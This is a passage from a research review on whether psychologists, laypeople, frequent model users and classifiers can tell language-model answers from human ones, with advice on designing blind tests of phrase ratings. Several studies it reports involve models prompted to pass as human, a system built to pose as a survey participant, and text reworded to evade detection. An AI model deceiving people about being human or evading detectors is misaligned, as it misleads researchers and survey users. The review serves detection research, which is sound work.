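Experimenters can also ask judges for a guess without mentioning a machine. Colby's team took the idea for their first test from the psychologist Robert Abelson, who had proposed asking judges to tell apart two kinds of people. With phrase ratings, judges could try to tell British volunteers' sheets from American ones. Suppose they are right 70% of the time. The experimenters then replace some of the British sheets with sheets from a model told to answer as a British person would. If the judges are now right 90% of the time, the model is exaggerating what makes British answers distinctive, and if they are right only 55% of the time,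 its answers are not British enough. A result near 70% would mean that the model resembles British volunteers in the ways that set them apart from Americans, though it could still differ from both groups in ways the judges had no reason to look for.

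## What untrained judges and computer classifiers can detect

A panel's score is hard to interpret without knowing how other judges would do on the same answers. Psychologists' recognising 60% of a model's sheets is impressive if members of the public recognise 45%, but much less so if a simple program recognises 90%. Researchers have tested the public and programs as judges, mostly on material other than phrase ratings.

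### One word association at a time

The study closest to a blind test of semantic judgments comes from Gabriel Kreiman's laboratory at Boston Children's Hospital. The September 2025 version of its paper, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, covers three language tasks and three picture tasks. The laboratory collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems, then ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges.

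In the word association task, 40 people and five models, which were already old at the time, gave one-word associations for 150 cue words. Two versions of GPT-3, curie and davinci, answered a prompt. The other three models (Word2Vec, GPT-2 and another version of GPT-3) represent each word as a list of numbers, and the experimenters took the word whose numbers were closest to the cue's. The experimenters used the same software to clean up all the answers and kept the sources hidden while doing so.

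Another 211 people then judged the associations. They saw one cue and one association at a time and said whether the association came from a person or a machine. They labelled 58% of people's associations "human" and 47% of the models' associations "machine". The laboratory averages the two figures:

detectability = ½ × [P("human" | person) + P("machine" | model)]

Judges scored about 0.53, where 0.5 means they cannot tell the sources apart. They said "human" for 58% of people's words and 53% of the models' words. They recognised 58% of Word2Vec's associations as machine-made but only 41% of davinci's, so they took davinci for a person about as often as they did real people.

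This result probably reflects the test more than the models, since a judge who sees only "beach" and "sand" has almost nothing to go on. The attention check was also very easy. It repeated cues as their own associations, and someone who notices that "beach, beach" is odd may still miss a subtler oddity. This happened in a task with eye movements. Judges were right 82% of the time about fake recordings in which the eye kept returning to one random spot, but they did no better than chance when the experimenters laid a person's eye movements over the wrong picture. The equivalent for word associations would be to swap answers between cues, much like shuffling the ratings on a sheet.

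Computer classifiers did far better than people on the same associations. The laboratory trained three support vector machines, which look for the boundary between two classes, on the distance between each cue and its association. They measured this distance using word representations from Word2Vec, GPT-2 and GPT-3 respectively. Part of their success came from how the associations were generated. Three of the five models had supplied the word closest to the cue, so a classifier that measured distance in the same way recognised their answers almost perfectly. The laboratory pooled the three classifiers' results, which reduces this advantage but does not remove it.

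The classifiers still outperformed people when tested on models that were not in their training data. They also did so when trained on only 40 examples, a limit set to match a version of the test in which human judges practised with feedback. The feedback did not significantly improve people's accuracy. Even ChatGPT, given no examples, did slightly better than people.

Training mattered more for image captions. The fully trained classifier recognised 83% of machine captions without seeing the pictures, while people who saw the pictures recognised 46%. When trained on only 40 examples, the classifier did worse than people. Researchers should therefore compare a panel of psychologists who have seen few model answers with a program that has seen equally few, as well as with the best program available.

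The laboratory later had GPT-4o do all six tasks, and its detectability ranged from 0.44 to 0.56. Judges' education made no significant difference in the language tasks, but 33 AI experts recognised more of the machine answers than other people did.

### The same model with and without a persona

People have much more evidence to judge from in a conversation. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had interrogators exchange messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then say which was the person. They analysed 1,023 of these games, played by 126 students and 158 Prolific participants. In every prompt, they told the language model to pass for a person, and in some they also described a persona, a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang.

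| Machine | Chosen as the human, with persona | Chosen as the human, without persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 21% |
| ELIZA (a simple chatbot from the 1960s) | not applicable | 23% |

In a later study with 15-minute games, interrogators judged GPT-5 with the persona to be the human 59% of the time and LLaMa 56%, so even with extra time they could not reliably identify the real person.

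The interrogators mostly relied on the witness's manner. They made small talk in 61% of the games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour and the like in half, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned linguistic style (27%) and how the conversation flowed (23%). But they were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its instructions, which a judge can't do with a finished sheet.

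Ignorance was also a good clue, since a witness who didn't know something that any AI should know was usually a person. A psychologist could look for this on a sheet of phrase ratings, for example in a volunteer who admits to never having heard of a "hen party". Questions about human experiences were among the least effective, probably because the training text is full of answers to them. French's narrower advice, to ask about associations that people have but rarely write down, still makes sense.

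Changing only the prompt raised the rate at which GPT-4.5 was judged human from 36% to 73%, so the result applies to the model and prompt together. The 73% is also closer to a best case than a typical one, because Jones and Bergen chose this persona and these models after trying five prompts and seven models. According to UC San Diego's account, Bergen interprets the results to mean that the models can appear human-like but are less able to work out how to do so.

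Jones and Bergen argue that the need for a persona doesn't undermine the result, since every program needs some instructions and developers could train a model to behave this way without a prompt. That is a fair answer for a test of whether a machine can pass for a person. But in a test of plain judgments, volunteers have an age, a country and a history, which a model lacks unless someone supplies them. Experimenters could run the model once with exactly the volunteers' instructions, and again with short descriptions of people who match the comparison sample. They should report the two results separately. If the ratings barely change, the persona mainly affects how the model writes.

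Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time, so they were right only 27% of the time. If they could not tell it from a person, they would have been right half the time. They had noticed a real difference but drawn the wrong conclusion from it, and reversing their verdicts would have given the right answer 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen reply that some people also come across as more human than others. This is surely true, but they ran no games between two people, which would have shown how often one person beats another by such a margin. They also say that the test measures perceived human-likeness, or how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human being.

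That idea seems to depend on shared background. The students chose LLaMa with the persona as the human 45% of the time, compared with 65% for the Prolific participants, possibly because they could ask their fellow students about campus life. Knowledge of language models did not consistently predict accuracy. The difference between the two groups is a reason to recruit psychologists for a blind test who know the population the comparison sample comes from.

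### Judges who only read

A panel that reads finished sheets cannot ask questions, which might make its judgments considerably less accurate. *Judging the Judges*, by Rathi, Bergen and Jones, measured how much this matters for untrained judges. In 616 conversations, a student questioned a single witness, either another student or a machine (usually GPT-4o). Fifty more students then read 50 of the transcripts each and judged whether the witness was a human or a machine. GPT-4o judged the transcripts too.

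| Judge | People recognised | Machines recognised | Overall accuracy | Average of the first two columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who asked the questions | 71% | 60% | 64% | 65.5% |
| Students who read the transcripts | 73% | 53% | 60% | 63% |
| GPT-4o, reading the transcripts | 92% | 25% | 49% | 58.5% |

The overall accuracy is misleading because 395 of the 616 conversations (64%) were with machines, so a judge who always said "machine" would have done as well as the students who asked the questions. The last column corrects for this by giving people and machines equal weight. On this measure, the readers did only slightly worse than the questioners, and the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4o could tell the sources apart to some extent, but it said "human" far too often.

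An earlier version of the experiment found a gap of about 16 points between questioners and readers, but the two groups came from different populations. With that difference removed, untrained judges seem to do only slightly worse when they read instead of asking questions. The disadvantage might be larger for psychologists, if they know better questions to ask. The readers also benefited from questions that someone had chosen to expose a machine, whereas a judge of phrase ratings depends entirely on the phrases the experimenters chose.

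The prompt affected readers' judgments at least as much as it affected interrogators'. When GPT-4o had instructions to write informally and make mistakes, readers judged it to be human 84% of the time, more often than they judged real people to be human. When it had minimal instructions, they judged it to be human 30% of the time.

Readers of the same transcript disagreed roughly a third of the time. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.54. They did not improve over the 50 transcripts, so experimenters shouldn't expect judges to learn from practice without feedback.

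### Programs that recognise a model by its ratings

Conversations and explanations contain many clues to their source besides the judgments themselves, and removing them all is difficult. In *Who's Your Judge?*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) tried to recognise models from ratings alone. They had in mind academic reviewers who submit a model's scores for a paper without comments. Their program takes a group of items, such as papers, and one source's ratings of them, then decides whether the source was a person or a model.

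The program uses the ratings, simple measurements of each item (such as its length, range of vocabulary, readability and grammatical complexity), and ratings of the item's style, wording and quality by another language model, Qwen3-8B. The last two help because models share certain biases. If models tend to overrate long, polished texts, then high ratings for such texts are a sign that the rater is a model.

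For each item, the program computes a number z that is higher the more the rating looks like a model's. It then adds these up over the k items in the group:

score = z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ

Li and colleagues tested the program on four collections of human ratings, to which they added ratings by 20 models. The table gives results for groups of four items. F1 combines the share of model groups that a program detects with the share of the groups it flags that did come from models. A perfect score is 100. The simpler detector is a small language model that is given the ratings without the extra measurements.

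| What people and models rated | Scores per item | F1, simpler detector | F1, full program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot replies, on helpfulness and four other scales | 5 | 98.1 | 99.5 |
| Papers submitted to an AI conference | 5 | 96.2 | 97.0 |
| How relevant passages are to a question | 1 | 30.0 | 82.6 |
| Which of two chatbot replies is better | 1 | 50.9 | 74.0 |

When each item had five scores, the ratings alone were nearly enough for the program to tell models from people, because people and models combine the scores differently. With one score per item, the program also needed information about the items. Phrase ratings have one score per item, so a program for them could use how common each word is, how often the two words occur together and how concrete they are. If a model's ratings follow one of these measurements more closely than people's do, the program can learn to use that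 difference.

The results also suggest that experimenters could make it easier to tell a volunteer's sheet from the model's by asking both to rate each phrase for familiarity as well as sense, on a scale with more than two or three points. When Li and colleagues gave the program one score per paper instead of five, F1 fell from 97.2 to 72.3. When they reduced the seven-point scale for comparing replies to little more than a choice of the better one, F1 fell from 72.9 to 57.7.

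Much of the program's success came from training on ratings from the model it had to detect. When Li and colleagues mixed ratings from up to ten models, F1 for the chatbot replies fell from 99.8 to 66.9. Larger models and models trained to reason were also harder to detect. Psychologists who have never studied any model's ratings are in a worse position than this program, although they may know much more about people's ratings.

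### How many answers one verdict should rest on

Li and colleagues also varied the number of items in a group. For comparisons of two replies, F1 rose from 63.9 with one comparison per group to 85.0 with sixteen.

A simple calculation shows why the number matters so much. Suppose that every answer is equally revealing, that the answers are independent, and that the judge combines them perfectly. With k answers, the total evidence grows in proportion to k, but the random variation grows only in proportion to √k. If a judge's accuracy with one answer is a₁, the accuracy with k answers is then

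aₖ = Φ(√k × Φ⁻¹(a₁))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The first row below starts from the human judges' accuracy with one word association in Kreiman's laboratory. The last is close to the program's result with one comparison.

| Accuracy with 1 answer | With 4 answers | With 16 answers | With 40 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 55% | 60% | 65% |
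| 58% | 66% | 79% | 90% |
| 64% | 76% | 92% | 99% |

Judges who seem to be guessing when they see one association could thus be right about two-thirds of the time when they see forty. They would need about 180 to reach 80% accuracy.

These figures are upper limits. If F1 is treated as accuracy, which is only roughly right, the formula predicts about 92% for sixteen comparisons, but the program reached 85%. Its sixteen comparisons provided only as much information as eight or nine independent ones, probably because one source's answers repeat much of the same evidence. At that rate, forty answers would provide as much information as about 21 independent ones, and the last column would fall to roughly 61%, 82% and 95%. People are also unlikely to combine forty clues as efficiently as a program that adds them up.

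Judges should decide whether the answers came from a person or the model after reading a whole sheet of about forty. Sixteen might be enough if a pilot shows that judges can identify the source fairly well from single answers. Verdicts on single answers can help experimenters find which phrases reveal the model, but a judge's failure to recognise the model from one answer is almost no evidence that its judgments are human-like.

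### Three questions that were enough

Far fewer answers can be enough when people and models answer the questions very differently and the judge knows how models answer. Dgani, Geva and Goldstein (2026) showed this in *Just Be Human* with eleven questions from research on cognitive biases, the systematic errors people make in judgment. One question mentions a randomly drawn number, 65, and then asks what percentage of African countries are in the United Nations. Another asks how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" to expect in four pages of a novel.

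Dgani and colleagues put the questions to 914 people on Prolific and to 12 models, including ChatGPT 6 Astra and Claude 5.0 Opus. They also included a system that another researcher, Sean Westwood, had designed to pass as a human survey participant. They trained a standard classifier on the raw answers, without information about which were biased or correct, and always tested it on a model left out of the training data.

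The classifier's average AUC was 0.993, where 1 is perfect, and it didn't change when the classifier used only the three most informative questions. For Westwood's system, the AUC was 0.983. These results cover much newer models than the other studies do and leave little doubt that some short sets of questions can still distinguish people from models.

Each person answered all eleven questions in one session, but Dgani and colleagues usually asked a model each question separately and joined answers from different runs into one "respondent". Such a respondent could combine answers that the model would never give together in one session. This probably doesn't explain the result, since Westwood's system answered in whole sessions and was almost as easy to detect.

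The researchers made the task harder for the classifier. Gemini 3.6 Flash at first gave no direct answer to one question 90% of the time, so they kept asking until they had enough answers. They also removed an "I don't know" option from the prompt for Westwood's system because no human participant had used it. Both steps were reasonable, since evasive or "I don't know" answers would have identified the source at once, but they also hid part of how the models behave.

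Several of the eleven questions have a correct answer, unlike ratings of phrases such as "cake apple". One is how many two-person committees a group of ten can form. A model that works out the answer, 45, may stand out from people who guess. The questions are also well known in psychology, so many of them probably appear in models' training data.

### Less human-like, or only detectable?

A program can sometimes recognise a model's responses when human judges can't. If the program used the ratings or associations themselves, the model's judgments differ from people's in some way that the judges can't see. But the program may have used only spelling or length, which would make the source detectable without showing that the judgments differ.

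Such a difference may still be tiny, because a program's accuracy depends on how much material it gets. By the formula above, a difference that allows 52.5% accuracy with one answer would allow about 90% with 400 independent answers, even though the model's answers would be just as human-like. A classifier's 90% accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without the number of answers behind each verdict. The size of the difference on a typical answer is more informative.

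A program can also recognise a model whose every answer is ordinary. For example, people's answers to three questions with five options each might be spread evenly over all 125 combinations, while a model gives the same combination every time. A program that has learned this combination would identify all of the model's answer sheets and misclassify fewer than 1% of people's, for an AUC of 0.996. But because some people also give those three answers, a psychologist looking at one of the model's sheets would have no reason to find it strange.

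In this example, the model's answers vary less than people's, but each answer sheet could be a real person's. A similar lack of variation may partly explain the results from Dgani and colleagues. But their classifier recognised models it had never seen, so the models must also have shared something that set them apart from most people.

Experimenters can judge how large the difference between the model and people is by training the same program to tell groups of people apart, such as British and American volunteers, with the same number of answers and training sheets. If it separates the two nationalities as well as it separates the model from either, the model differs from people no more than these two groups differ from each other. If it separates the model much better, experimenters can show the psychologists which phrases it relied on. The psychologists may then recognise the pattern,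 or they may say that it is well within what they see from volunteers.

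## Whether specialists detect more than other people

No published study appears to have asked psychologists or cognitive scientists to decide, blind, whether semantic judgments came from people or from a language model. The word association task in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* used suitable material, but its judges were members of the public. Researchers who recruited psychologists, therapists or linguists as blind judges gave them longer texts, such as abstracts, advice and short stories.

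Judges can have three kinds of expertise. A psychologist who has collected ratings for years may know how people answer. Someone who works with chatbots every day may know how models answer. A judge may also have practiced by making many guesses and learning after each one whether it was right. The most informative studies compare two groups of judges on the same material. When the material differs, accuracies of 52% in one study and 94% in another may only mean that one set of texts was easier.

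### Psychologists and linguists reading abstracts

For his honours thesis, *Distinguishing AI and Human-Authored Abstracts* (2023), Omar Siddique showed 56 psychology students and researchers ten abstracts each. Five came from leading psychology journals. ChatGPT had written the other five from details of real studies, including their methods and results. The judges were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They said "AI" for 47% of ChatGPT's abstracts and 43% of the real ones. (The thesis counts 663 verdicts, although 56 people with ten abstracts each would produce 560, so these percentages may be slightly off.)

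In Siddique's (2024) thesis, *Can academics tell the difference between AI-generated and human-authored content?*, the most experienced judges scored lowest. Siddique used d′ to measure how well people told AI-generated abstracts from human-written ones. A d′ of 0 means guessing, and someone who separates them well scores around 2. The average was −0.10 for the 14 researchers who had finished their postgraduate degrees, 0.18 for current postgraduates and 0.19 for undergraduates. The thesis calls this difference statistically significant, but the analysis seems to count each person ten times, once per abstract. If each person counts once and the effect size stays the same, the test statistic falls from 5.88 to about 0.6, which is no evidence of a difference. Siddique also urged caution because the sample was small.

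Linguists did no better. Casal and Kessler (2023), in *Can linguists distinguish between ChatGPT/AI and human writing?*, recruited 72 reviewers from the editorial boards of applied linguistics journals, seven of whom worked on the psychology of language. Each read four abstracts, some from published articles and some written by the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and rated each one on a seven-point scale from "definitely AI" to "definitely human". They identified 38.9% of the abstracts correctly.

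Casal and Kessler counted "not sure" as a wrong answer, so a score of 38.9% doesn't necessarily mean the reviewers did worse than guessing. Judges with no ability would get that score if they said "not sure" about 22% of the time and guessed the rest of the time. If the reviewers said "not sure" less often, they did worse than chance.

Casal and Kessler also interviewed seven of the reviewers about their reasons. Most often, the reviewers attributed smooth, coherent abstracts to people and disjointed ones to the machine, but they were right in only 2 of the 9 cases where they used this criterion. They also took specific detail as a sign of a human author, and were right in 2 of 7 cases. These numbers are tiny. The reviewers knew what a good abstract looks like but assumed that the machine would write a bad one. Siddique's judges gave ChatGPT's abstracts a mean score of 16.5 out of 25 for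 text quality, against 15.2 for the real ones.

### Therapists reading transcripts and advice

Therapists have also had trouble telling chatbots from people. In *Human-Human vs Human-AI Therapy*, Kuhail, Alturki and colleagues (2024) gave 63 therapists transcripts of clients' early therapy sessions with either a human therapist or the chatbot Pi. The judges included psychologists, counsellors and psychiatrists, according to Florida Tech's *AI or Therapist*. They correctly identified the transcripts as human or AI 53.9% of the time, no better than chance, and on average rated Pi's sessions higher in quality.

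Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, gave 23 licensed therapists and 150 members of the public the same task between November 2024 and January 2025. Participants read three questions from a public advice forum, each with one answer by a therapist and one by ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. They first rated the answers without being told that an AI might have written some of them. They then saw the answers again and rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that an AI had written each one.

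Both groups placed both answers correctly about 45 to 60% of the time, so there is no sign that the therapists did better than everyone else. Wang and colleagues put chance at 16%, because two of the five points count as correct for each answer (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16). This assumes that a guesser uses all five points equally. Someone who never picked the middle point would get both right 25% of the time, and someone who assumed that each pair contained one machine answer would do so 50% of the time. The result could therefore be well above chance or close to it.

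Both groups also made poor use of an obvious clue, the length of the answers. Judging by the length differences that Wang and colleagues report, a randomly chosen ChatGPT answer was longer than a randomly chosen therapist's answer about 98% of the time. The figure was similar for Llama and about 83% for Gemini. Anyone who knew that chatbots write long answers could have identified the source of most answers from their length alone.

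Mental health professionals sometimes rate a human therapist above an AI one. Psychiatric News (2025) describes a study by Acevedo and colleagues in which 75 professionals read two transcripts of therapy with the same role-playing patient, one conducted by a psychiatrist and the other by ChatGPT-3.5. Without knowing that AI was involved, 43% rated the psychiatrist as very skilful and 16% rated ChatGPT that way. The study used only one psychiatrist, so it's unclear how much of the gap reflects that person's skill rather than a general difference between people and machines. ChatGPT-3.5 was also an old model by then. Still, the results are the opposite of those for Pi, so quality ratings don't reliably show whether a therapist is a person or a machine.

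### Philosophy and short stories

In two other studies, specialists did clearly better than chance. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, and collected four answers to each from the model without picking the best. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work picked out his answer from the five 51% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

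Choosing among five answers is harder than classifying one. Under the standard statistical model of such choices, the Dennett specialists' score of 51% takes about as much ability as classifying single answers correctly 70% of the time. Readers of philosophy blogs scored 48%, which corresponds to about 68%, and ordinary participants were close to chance. Some knowledge of philosophy evidently helped, but years of studying Dennett added very little.

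The best result for judges trained in psychology comes from Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024), in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*. They asked 60 people and 60 language models to write stories of up to five sentences around three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". Two psychology graduate students with creative writing experience read all 431 usable stories blind, rated each for creativity and said whether a person or an AI had written it. The students identified the source correctly 94% of the time, compared with 81% for 96 members of the public and 71% for three language models. The figures for people seem to come from combining the verdicts of both students, or of five laypeople, on each story, so a single judge of either kind would probably have done worse.

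The students' result has at least two possible explanations besides their training in psychology. They had written fiction themselves, and they had read far more of the stories. Each student read 431, while each layperson judged about 14 on average (five laypeople judged each of 273 stories). The phrase "in the heart of the" occurred 33 times in the models' stories, while no five-word phrase occurred more than twice in the stories by people. A student reading 431 stories would surely notice this repetition, which a layperson reading 14 might miss.

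The creativity ratings support the exposure explanation. On a five-point scale, the two students rated the human stories 1.25 points higher than the models' stories, whereas the laypeople rated the models' stories 1.19 points higher. The best predictor of the students' ratings was how much a story differed from the others written around the same three words, which a judge can only see after reading the others. The laypeople's ratings were higher for stories that used more distinct words and lower for stories that were more unusual.

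Writing teachers also did well at telling students' texts from a model's. TESOL's *(How) Can I Tell If ChatGPT Wrote My Students' Assignments?* reports that teachers who had taught a writing course classified 30 summaries of a newspaper article, half by students on the course and half by ChatGPT, with 82% accuracy. The teachers knew how a particular population typically writes, including its mistakes. That knowledge is closer than the ability to recognize a good abstract to what a psychologist would bring to a sheet of phrase ratings. The study had no comparison group, so it does not show whether other readers would have found the students' texts just as easy to spot.

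### People who know how models write

The two groups of judges that differed most were divided by how they used language models, not by academic training. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired nine freelancers to read published non-fiction articles and model-written ones with matching titles and similar lengths. When GPT-4o wrote the machine articles, the four freelancers who never used language models, or used them only for things other than writing, labelled 57% of its articles and 52% of the human ones as AI-generated. The five who often used models for writing or editing recognised 93% of GPT-4o's articles and mislabelled only 3 or 4% of the human ones.

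Russell and colleagues first tested five people, found one who was almost perfect, and then looked for four more with a similar background. All four also did well, so luck is an unlikely explanation. In four further rounds with new articles, the five read texts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-Pro, including texts that a model had reworded or "humanized" to escape detection. Their majority vote was wrong about one of the 300 articles. Familiarity with models may not explain all of their accuracy, since professional editors may also read more closely than other people.

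Their individual results show how this kind of knowledge can go out of date. One of the five relied heavily on words that ChatGPT overuses. When the articles came from Claude, that judge recognised 80% of them instead of 97%, and mislabelled 30% of the human-written ones. Another took contractions and slang as signs of a human author. That judge recognised 87% or more of the machine articles in the first three rounds, but only 17% of o1-Pro's, and none once o1-Pro was instructed to avoid detection.

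### Which kind of expertise the results favour

Five studies allow a comparison between judges on the same material:

| Material | More expert judges | Their accuracy | Other judges | Their accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett's answers and GPT-3's (chance 20%) | 25 Dennett experts | 51% | Philosophy blog readers | 48% |
| Mental-health advice, both answers right (chance 16 to 50%) | 23 therapists | 45 to 60% | 150 members of the public | 45 to 60% |
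| Psychology abstracts (chance 50%) | 14 researchers | about 48% | 27 undergraduates | about 54% |
| Short stories (chance 50%) | 2 psychology graduate students | 94% | 96 members of the public | 81% |
| Non-fiction articles by people and GPT-4o (chance 50%) | 5 frequent users of models | about 94% | 4 people who rarely used them | about 52% |

Expertise in the subject made little difference in the first three rows. It may have made a difference in the fourth, but the students had also seen thirty times as many stories. Knowledge of how models write produced the gap in the last row, and AI experts likewise recognised more machine answers than other judges in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*. On this evidence, people who use models for writing are a better choice than psychologists for detecting a model's prose.

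Practice with feedback has been tested much less, and none of these studies gave it to specialists. *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* cites a 2021 experiment by Clark and colleagues in which brief training raised laypeople's accuracy at recognising machine text to no more than 57%. Feedback brought no significant improvement in the word association task either.

Feedback may still help despite these failures. Russell and colleagues gave their frequent users no feedback, but those users had already read a lot of text that they knew came from a model because they had requested it themselves. Reading labelled examples for months may teach people to detect model text even if half an hour of training does not. If so, knowledge of models and practice with feedback partly overlap, and the useful question is how many labelled examples a judge has seen.

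### From prose to ratings

A sheet of ratings would lack most of the cues the frequent users relied on. They mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36% and grammar or punctuation in 25%. If the sheet included written explanations, the frequent users would probably do well, but they would be recognising the model's style rather than its judgments.

The poor results of psychologists and therapists may not transfer to ratings either. Knowing how volunteers answer questions does not help a psychologist judge an abstract, which is a formulaic text by a trained writer. The therapists judged what other therapists had written, but their expertise is largely about clients. Phrase ratings come from ordinary volunteers, whose answers some psychologists study. Judging these ratings would therefore be the first real test of the knowledge that makes psychologists attractive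 as judges.

There is good evidence that specialist knowledge *could* help, though it comes from computer analysis. Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, gave 30 short tasks, mostly from cognitive psychology, to 97 people and to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 13 of the tasks, the models' scores did not differ significantly from people's. A program given only the scores on these tasks could hardly separate the two groups (an average AUC of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance). The AUC rose to 0.88 when the program was then given measures that psychologists use to study how people reach their answers. In a gambling task, for example, one measure was how often a player repeats a choice after a win and switches after a loss.

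Part of the gain may come from having more data, since the program got one score per task in the first analysis and several measures in the second. It also learned from labelled examples, which an unaided psychologist doesn't have. But psychologists had found these measures worth recording long before language models existed, and the measures revealed differences that were not visible in the scores.

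Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, found a similar pattern in 54 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on text versions of 13 psychological tasks. One was the n-back task, in which people see a series of items and say whether each matches the one *n* places earlier. Some items are lures, which resemble a match and tempt people into a false alarm. Like people, the models reported matches for lures more often than for control items, but they also raised far more false alarms than people do on ordinary items. A layperson who had heard of the lure effect might accept the models' responses as human, while a memory researcher should notice the other errors at once.

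For phrase ratings, the order of the answers is the closest thing to a measure of how the rater produced them. People may drift towards the rating they gave last, or settle into a habit after a few easy phrases. Experimenters who want psychologists to use their knowledge of these tendencies should print the phrases in the order each source rated them, because an alphabetical list would hide such patterns.

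Developers could train a model to reproduce these patterns as well. Rmus and colleagues tested Centaur, a version of Llama trained on 10.7 million human decisions from psychological experiments. A classifier labelled 44% of its runs as human, compared with 20% or fewer for the standard models. Other models, trained directly on the process measures for one task, came even closer to people on that task. On a different task, they largely lost their advantage over models trained only to imitate people's choices. A psychologist's knowledge of typical human behaviour would therefore be most useful on tasks and questions that developers have not anticipated.

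Experimenters could test which kinds of expertise help with this task by giving the same sheets to psychologists, frequent users of models and members of the public. Each judge would see some sheets with only ratings and some with explanations. If frequent users do best on the sheets with explanations and psychologists do best on those with only ratings, both kinds of expertise help, but with different parts of an answer.

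### How specialist knowledge can mislead

Psychologists may detect more than other people because they know which errors people typically make, how large known effects are and how widely people's answers vary, but this knowledge can also mislead them.

Famous test items are the clearest risk. A psychologist who recognises a question from a well-known experiment also remembers what most people answered, and a model trained on the paper may reproduce that answer. A volunteer unfamiliar with the experiment may answer differently, and the psychologist may then mistake the model's textbook response for the human one. Changing the wording helps, because models' answers seem to track such changes less closely than people's do. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that small changes of wording with large effects on meaning produced notable differences between people's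 answers and models', even Centaur's. But a judge who skims a familiar-looking item may also miss the change, which is another reason to write new items.

Many specialists also have a stake in the answer. In the dispute over grammaticality judgments, one team attributed volunteers' unexpected answers mostly to slips and the other to real differences between speakers, so judges from the two teams could interpret the same odd rating in opposite ways. Someone who has argued in print that models lack a grasp of bodily experience may be quick to attribute any dull rating of a body-related word to a machine. Blinding does not remove such expectations, because judges still apply them when guessing the source. Experimenters can ask prospective judges beforehand how human-like they expect the model to be, recruit people with different views, and report whether their verdicts differed.

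The four people in Russell and colleagues' study who rarely used models were close to guessing, yet their average confidence was 4.03 out of 5, not far below the frequent users' 4.39. Casal and Kessler's linguists were less confident. Before the test, 29 of the 72 leaned towards thinking they could tell the sources apart, 25 leaned the other way and 18 were neutral. Specialists can also go wrong because they can explain almost anything, as when psychiatrists took PARRY's failures for symptoms. In ordinary research, a psychologist who attributes odd ratings to boredom rarely finds out whether the volunteer was bored.

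### A qualifying test and a short training phase

Being a psychologist doesn't guarantee that someone can do this task. Experimenters can test for the ability using sheets whose sources they know.

The qualifying sheets should have the same format as those in the main test but come from different volunteers, phrases and models. Suppose each candidate classifies 20 sheets, half of them completed by people, and must get at least 15 right. Only about 2% of people who guess would pass, but a judge whose true accuracy is 70% would pass only 42% of the time, so the test would reject most moderately good judges. With 40 sheets and a pass mark of 26, about 4% of guessers and 81% of judges with 70% accuracy would pass. The longer test is worth the extra effort and could perhaps be spread over two sessions.

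Even then, some candidates will pass by luck. If 60 candidates all guessed, two or three would reach 26. The chosen judges' qualifying scores therefore overstate their ability, and the experimenters need fresh sheets with known sources to measure it. They can mix these sheets into the main test without telling the judges which they are. Russell and colleagues did something similar when they followed their first round with four more.

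Candidates should also state how sure they are of each verdict, from 50% to 100%. When a good judge says 80%, about eight in ten of those verdicts should be correct. Someone who says 90% but is right on 55% of those verdicts is overconfident, and the experimenters can tell them so before the main test.

Training could begin with an hour in which the judges enter phrases into several models and read the responses, which would give them some of the experience that frequent users have. They would then classify about 20 practice sheets, writing down a reason for each verdict and learning the source right afterwards. The written reasons would help them see which of their rules fail. For example, a linguist who wrote "coherent, so human" nine times and was wrong seven times would presumably drop that rule.

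The practice sheets should come from at least two families of models, and the final round of practice, without feedback, should include one the judges have not seen. Otherwise the judges may learn only one model's habits, like the freelancer who looked for ChatGPT's favourite words in Claude's articles. If their accuracy falls sharply on the unfamiliar model, their training is unlikely to help with the model in the main test.

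Experimenters can separate the effect of training from what psychologists already know by training a random half of the psychologists and a random half of a group of laypeople. Comparing the untrained groups shows how much psychologists' prior knowledge helps, and comparing the trained groups shows whether it still helps once everyone has seen examples. The gap between psychologists and laypeople could even grow with training if psychologists are quicker to see what is odd about a model's ratings.

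Judges who rate the sheets on scales before they learn that a machine took part need a different qualifying test, because labelled machine sheets would reveal the study's purpose. Experimenters can show them ten new phrases and ask them to predict how many of fifty volunteers would choose each rating from 0 to 4. They then compare the predictions with the real ratings and with predictions by members of the public. This directly measures how well the judges know how people answer, including how much people disagree. If the psychologists' predictions are no more accurate than the public's, there is little reason to expect psychologists to be better judges of how human a sheet looks.

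## How many experts and items are needed, and what a failure to distinguish shows

If 54% of a panel's verdicts are right, the experts may be barely able to tell the model from people, or they may be fairly good at it but call nearly every sheet "model". There may also be too few verdicts to draw a conclusion.

### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory separates how well judges tell two sources apart (sensitivity) from how readily they give one of the two answers (bias). A hit is a model's sheet that a judge calls "model", and a false alarm is a person's sheet that a judge calls "model". Sensitivity is

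d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

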